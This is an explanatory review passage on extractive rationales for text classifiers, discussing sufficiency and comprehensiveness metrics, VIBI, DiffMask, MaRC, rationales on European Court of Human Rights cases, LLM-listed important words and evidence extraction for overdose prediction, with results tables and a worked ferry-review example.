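If a sufficiency score measures how informative a rationale is, rationales with good scores should also help a classifier learn. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested this with human rationales in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), using four language models of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and six datasets. Four of the datasets cover arguments, film reviews, hate speech and inference between sentences. The other two involve detecting a type of phrase or name. Including variants, the datasets gave 14 tasks, and they trained each model three times on each.

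The researchers taught models from the rationales by adding a loss term that pushed the last layer's attention weights towards the marked words. This raised average F1 on 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. BERT's gains were the most reliable. The largest benefit they highlight was in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data, where BERT's F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

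Sufficiency did not predict where the rationales would help. For BERT, better sufficiency went with larger gains, but with only six datasets the correlation of −0.49 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to find the marked words itself. On the hate-speech data, however, rationales that included every word marked by any annotator had better sufficiency scores than those limited to words that all annotators marked and, as expected, mostly led to larger gains.

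BERT and GPT-Neo were often more accurate on individual texts with poor sufficiency scores, where the rationale alone supported the label much less than the full text did. Kamp and colleagues had expected the opposite. They conclude that the score measures the effect of the surrounding words more than the strength of the rationale, and they suggest calling it "contextual impact".

The formula itself may produce part of this pattern. Their example computes the score for the correct label, not the predicted one. In a two-label task, a score of 0.6 then requires the model to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so its prediction is right. A score of −0.6 requires a probability of at most 0.4, so the prediction is wrong. The model's accuracy would therefore differ between texts at the two extremes, whatever the rationales contained. The finding that sufficiency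 is a poor guide to choosing training rationales does not depend on this pattern, but it concerns human rationales and does not test whether a model's own rationales are faithful.

### What each test can rule out

The table assumes that each test works as designed and that the rationale gets a good score.

| Test | What a good score rules out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The model loses much confidence when it receives only the rationale | The rationale is a code, or the model used other words in the full text |
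| Comprehensiveness | The model is just as confident without the rationale | Confidence fell because the remaining text looked strange, or because a wrapper recognised it |
| Both scores after Counterfactual Training | Most of the effect of never having trained on fragments | The original model behaves differently, or someone has optimised the scores |
| ROAR | A new model can still learn the label from the remaining text | The selector used hidden inputs to decide what to display |
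| EVAL-X | The selected words are meaningless by themselves, such as full stops | The classifier decided first and then picked words to match |
| STRIPE-X | The choice of words reveals more about the label than the words do, if the estimates are accurate | The classifier under examination used the words differently |

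## Rationales from trained classifiers and large language models

An organisation that already uses a classifier may not want to replace it with a select-then-predict model. The rationale then has a different job. In a select-then-predict model, the selected text is the predictor's input. An ordinary classifier has used all ten sentences of the ferry review, so a rationale for its output is a claim about its behaviour, and the claim can be false. (FRESH also starts from a trained classifier, but it passes the extracts to a new one.)

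*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a rationale as a minimal set of words that is enough for the classifier to reach the same decision when all the other words are missing. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.92 for the whole ferry review, 0.88 for sentences 4 and 9, and 0.80 for sentence 4 alone. If "the same decision" means a probability of at least 0.85, the rationale is sentences 4 and 9. If it means at least 0.7, the rationale is sentence 4. The length of the rationale therefore depends on the choice of threshold.

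### An explainer that imitates the classifier

*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) applies the information bottleneck to existing classifiers. Its method, VIBI, selects parts of the input that carry little information about the input as a whole but a lot about the classifier's decision. VIBI uses this decision in place of the true label, so if the classifier wrongly labels the ferry review "positive", VIBI should find the text that led to the mistake.

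VIBI has an explainer network that selects features and an approximator network that predicts the classifier's output from them. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) contrasts VIBI with L2X, which is trained only to match the classifier's output and has no compression term.

VIBI's loss, like that of Paranjape and colleagues, multiplies its compression term by a weight β, but the two methods are tuned differently. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), which uses VIBI as a baseline, treats β as the control for brevity and tries values from 0.1 to 2. Paranjape and colleagues leave β at 1 and change π, the selection probability in their sparse prior. In their formula, doubling β raises the penalty for selecting a sentence with certainty as much as lowering π from 0.2 to 0.059 does. But a sentence that doesn't affect the prediction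 still ends up with a selection probability of π. A sparse prior therefore sets a selection rate, while β only sets how heavily compression is weighted against accuracy. In one comparison on IMDb reviews, tripling VIBI's β from 0.1 to 0.3 left its brevity score almost unchanged, at 3.81 and 3.82.

The approximator is a weak point because it learns from the explainer's selections. It could learn to infer the classifier's output from which words are selected, much as L2X's predictor learned to recognise digits from single pixels. A close match between the approximator's output and the classifier's would then not show that the classifier used the selected words.

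*Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* argues that imitating the classifier may be unnecessary, because training on the true labels finds features that are at least as useful. That may be a good way to find evidence in the data, but it can't explain why a particular classifier got the ferry review wrong.

### The fewest words that keep the prediction

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, run the original classifier on the masked text, so they need no approximator. Their method, DiffMask, solves this problem:

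minimise the number of unmasked words, subject to D(y‖ŷ) ≤ m.

Here y is the classifier's output for the full text, ŷ is its output for the masked text, D is a divergence between the two, and m is the largest divergence allowed. DiffMask minimises the rationale's length within this limit, whereas Bastings and colleagues fix the length and minimise the error. Both methods use a Lagrange multiplier to enforce their constraint.

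In the ferry example, the KL divergence is 0.008 nats for sentences 4 and 9 together and 0.055 nats for sentence 4 alone. With m = 0.02, the mask has to keep both sentences, and with m = 0.1, it can drop sentence 9.

De Cao and colleagues argue that searching for the smallest mask separately for each text gives misleading results. In their example, a network has to decide whether a sequence contains more eights than ones. The search keeps a single eight, because that digit alone produces the same answer. But the network must have counted both digits, since it is right on nearly every sequence. A model may have used a word even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, a problem they call hindsight bias.

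DiffMask trains a small interpreter network on many texts. The interpreter receives the classifier's internal vectors up to a chosen layer and selects which words to mask. It can drop a word only if those vectors already indicate that the word is unnecessary. A learned vector replaces each masked word, since an all-zero vector might carry information for the classifier.

Comparing layers also shows where in the network a word stops mattering. In one example, the model must find where the Broncos, an American football team, practised before the Super Bowl, and the passage also names their hotel. The interpreter could discard the hotel only after using the first 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers.

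De Cao and colleagues could work out which internal vectors the network used on the counting task. DiffMask's importance scores had an average divergence of 0.00 nats from this correct answer, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 nats for four other methods, including exact search. This is stronger evidence than agreement with people, but it comes from a network the researchers had designed so that its first part could only filter digits and its second part counted them, and nobody knows the correct answer for BERT.

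DiffMask keeps the classifier frozen, so the classifier can't learn to treat a full stop as "positive", as it could in joint training, unless it already does so. The interpreter can still find masked texts for which the classifier gives odd predictions, because the classifier was not trained on them.

### A new mask for every text

Brinner and Zarrieß take the per-text approach with MaRC (mask-based rationale creation), which they first published in 2023. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, describe how it finds a mask λ for one text by gradient descent, without changing the classifier. As in their single-network model, the mask blends the text with uninformative padding to make a rationale copy and a complement copy. The method minimises

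−L(rationale copy) + L(complement copy) + α₁(mean of λ)² − α₂(mean of log σ),

where L is the classifier's score for the class, such as its log-probability. The first term rewards sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. The third favours short rationales, and because it squares the average mask value, selecting 40 words of the ferry review costs four times as much as selecting 20.

The last term favours connected passages. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and its weight also affects the words around it:

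λⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−(i − j)²/σᵢ) ).

Suppose "dull" in sentence 4 has a weight of 4 and all the other weights are zero. The mask value for "dull" is 0.98. For the next word, it is 0.96 if the width is 4 and 0.52 if the width is 0.25. Rewarding large widths therefore makes the mask cover whole phrases, but the mask can still end sharply if a sharp end improves the other terms enough.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC with an ordinary BERT classifier on film reviews that people had highlighted exhaustively. In the table, average precision measures how highly a method ranks the words that people marked. Occlusion hides stretches of text and measures the effect. Shapley sampling adds words in random order and measures how each one changes the output.

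| Method | Token F1 | Average precision | IOU F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.448 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.380 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.381 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.439 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

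MaRC's rationales matched human ones best on all three measures, but its token F1 is not impressive. Brinner and Zarrieß report that people marked 31.4% of the words, so selecting the whole review would score about 0.48. The other two measures are better evidence because selecting everything would score badly on both.

Only Shapley sampling beat MaRC on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that Shapley sampling works in nearly the same way as those scores. MaRC has a similar advantage, because its first two terms reward almost the same things as the scores. Removing the complement term lowered comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304. Removing the term for connected passages lowered IOU F1 from 0.163 to 0.091 but slightly raised comprehensiveness, so making a rationale more readable can make it fit the classifier a little less well.

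The method is also slow. Extracting one rationale requires hundreds of runs of the classifier, which take two to three minutes for a long text with BERT.

### Extracts from human-rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, asked whether such extracts are useful to lawyers. Their classifier predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. They first had to build a new dataset, because one older collection labelled 3,549 training cases as non-violations when only 652 were. Most of the others were inadmissible cases that the court had never decided on the merits. On the new data, a version of BERT for legal text reached an F1 of 0.77.

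Namazov and colleagues compared MaRC with ISR, a method that tries seven ways of scoring words and several passage lengths for each text. ISR keeps the combination that changes the classifier's output most when the passage is hidden. They set a minimum of five tokens per passage and allowed several passages per case.

They normalise the faithfulness scores by comparing them with a blank text. The ferry classifier gives a probability of 0.92 for the full review, 0.88 for the rationale and 0.55 for the complement. If it gives 0.5 for a blank text, blanking the review lowers the probability by 0.42. Keeping only the rationale lowers it by 0.04, so normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.04/0.42, or 0.90. Removing the rationale lowers it by 0.37, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.37/0.42, or 0.88. Higher is better for both.

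| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from the extracts alone | F1 without the extracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Namazov and colleagues describe the faithfulness scores as strong, but that description fits MaRC better than ISR, whose sufficiency is barely above random. Even MaRC's result is doubtful, because F1 fell from 0.77 with the full texts to 0.58 with its extracts. The methods also select different amounts of text. When the researchers removed equal shares and retrained the classifier, attention did best, and ISR did better than MaRC.

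For the human evaluation, one legal expert marked rationales in the facts of ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation in each. Five cases concerned the right to a fair trial and five the right to private and family life. A second expert saw only the extracts from each source and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. MaRC's extracts met neither criterion in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's met neither in nine.

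Many of the extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based", or strings of paragraph numbers and dates. The first expert marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them. These human rationales were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens compared with 5,183), and the second expert found them far more sufficient.

The experiment supports the conclusion that a lawyer could not use these extracts. Namazov and colleagues go further and conclude that the models' reasons differ substantially from those of lawyers. The classifier may have relied on legally irrelevant details, or it may have used sensible evidence that the methods cut into pieces, and one expert's judgement of ten cases is too little evidence to tell which. Either way, a good faithfulness score did not make an extract useful to the lawyer.

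The researchers also tested whether language models could replace the second expert. The best of three open models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. With only 30 sets of extracts, this estimate is too uncertain to justify replacing the expert.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A large language model can label the ferry review and list words as the basis for its decision in a single answer, such as "negative: dull, bored, regretted". This list resembles a rationale but has no exclusion guarantee, because the model had the whole review in its input when it produced the label. The running time in sentence 10 could have determined the label even though it is not on the list.

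A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a list of words that it writes after the label can't have affected the label. Asking for the list first would not guarantee that the label depends only on the listed words, because the full review would still be in the input. A separate run that receives only the listed words would guarantee this, but that amounts to a select-then-predict model.

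In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues compared their attacker method with llama-3.1-8b-instruct, which they either gave two worked examples or fine-tuned on the labels. The table gives token F1 against human rationales. The last column is for FR trained with the attacker at a selection rate of about 10%.

| Task | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | FR with attacker |
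|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

Liu and colleagues did not limit the length of Llama's rationales. Judging by its precision and recall, the fine-tuned model selected about 9 to 11% of the words in the beer reviews, so it is fair to compare it with results at a 10% selection rate. FR, a small recurrent model, did better on three of the six tasks.

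The poor results with two examples came partly from failures to follow the instructions. When asked about a beer's appearance, Llama once quoted praise for its balance and aftertaste instead. Even after fine-tuning, about half of its answers on two of the hotel tasks contained no clear label, so Liu and colleagues did not report its accuracy.

This Llama model has only 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current large models can do. The comparison also measures only plausibility.

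Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, test the listed words against the model's behaviour. They also ask whether a counterfactual helps, meaning a minimally edited review that gets the opposite label. For sentence 4 of the ferry review, this might be "The script is sharp and the two leads look delighted." They compared three ways of asking for the most important words:

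- Direct: the model gives the label and the words in one answer.
- Parallel: the model writes a counterfactual, then picks the words by comparing the two versions.
- Sequential: the model picks the words directly, writes a counterfactual, then revises its list.

They score a list by masking its words and asking the same model to fill the gaps so as to reverse the sentiment. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews for which the model then gives the opposite label. The table covers 100 reviews from each dataset.

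| Dataset and words masked | Llama 3 70B: direct | Parallel | Sequential | GPT-4o: direct | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| IMDb, 3 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Counterfactuals helped in most of these comparisons, but the gains were small. GPT-4o's improvement on IMDb, for example, was two reviews in a hundred. The parallel method was more reliable than the sequential one, which sometimes did worse than asking directly.

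The decision-changing rate is also a weak test of importance. The model may fill each gap with a short phrase, so it can add a new opinion. If it replaced "Friday" in sentence 10 with "Friday, and I loved every minute", the label might change, although "Friday" had nothing to do with the original decision. Tan and colleagues compare only ways of prompting, so the scores don't show how much better the listed words are than random ones.

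Direct questioning has the practical advantage of needing only one call to the model. Tan and colleagues estimate that LIME and similar methods need 100 to 1,000 calls per text, which can make them too expensive to use with a commercial model.

### Extracting evidence with one model and deciding with another

Language models can also work within a select-then-predict design. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, built such a system for public-health officials. It predicts whether a death was an overdose from investigators' reports from the scene. These reports are available within days, while official confirmation of an overdose can take months.

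Experts supplied a list of relevant features, such as injection equipment at the scene or a history of opioid use. Three large models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, decided by majority vote whether each sentence was evidence for each feature. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Clinical ModernBERT, to reproduce these decisions. The smaller model extracts complete sentences, and a separate language model with 8 billion parameters predicts the outcome.

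The table gives macro-F1 on 927 test reports for two choices of the final classifier.

| Classifier's input | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences alone | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Full report and extracted sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Whether the extracts can replace the report depends on the classifier. Using only the extracts lowered performance by 3.3 points with Llama but by 0.1 points with Qwen3, where the difference in accuracy amounts to about three reports. Qwen3's result doesn't support Gupta and colleagues' claim that the extracts alone do significantly worse.

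The best system uses both inputs, so it has no exclusion guarantee and its extracts only highlight evidence. The best system with the guarantee scores 0.778, which is 5.3 points lower. It still beats the rule-based system already in use, which scores 0.721 using features that experts enter by hand.

Some of the gain from adding extracts may come from the three large models, because the extractor learned from their judgements and the extracts therefore pass on some of what those models can recognise. Agreement among the three models was low, with a three-way kappa of 0.36.

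The extractor has an unusual advantage for faithfulness because it was trained to find evidence for particular features, not to predict the outcome. Its training therefore puts much less pressure on it to encode a verdict than training with the predictor would. Jacovi and Goldberg could not find a selector without access to the task in existing work, and this extractor comes close to being one. But the choice of sentences may still carry information, since a report with no extracts probably does not describe an overdose. A simple classifier that received only the presence or absence of each feature scored 0.621, so the wording of the sentences also contributes a good deal.

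Separating extraction from classification also helps experts locate mistakes. In one overdose case, the system extracted a cut straw, a loose pill and powder in a plastic wrapper, but the classifier still predicted "no overdose". In another, the system extracted only statements that no drugs had been found and that the family knew of no drug use. The first mistake is in the classification and the second is in the extraction, which an expert could correct before the classifier runs. However, if the classifier also receives the full report, correcting the extracts may not change its answer.
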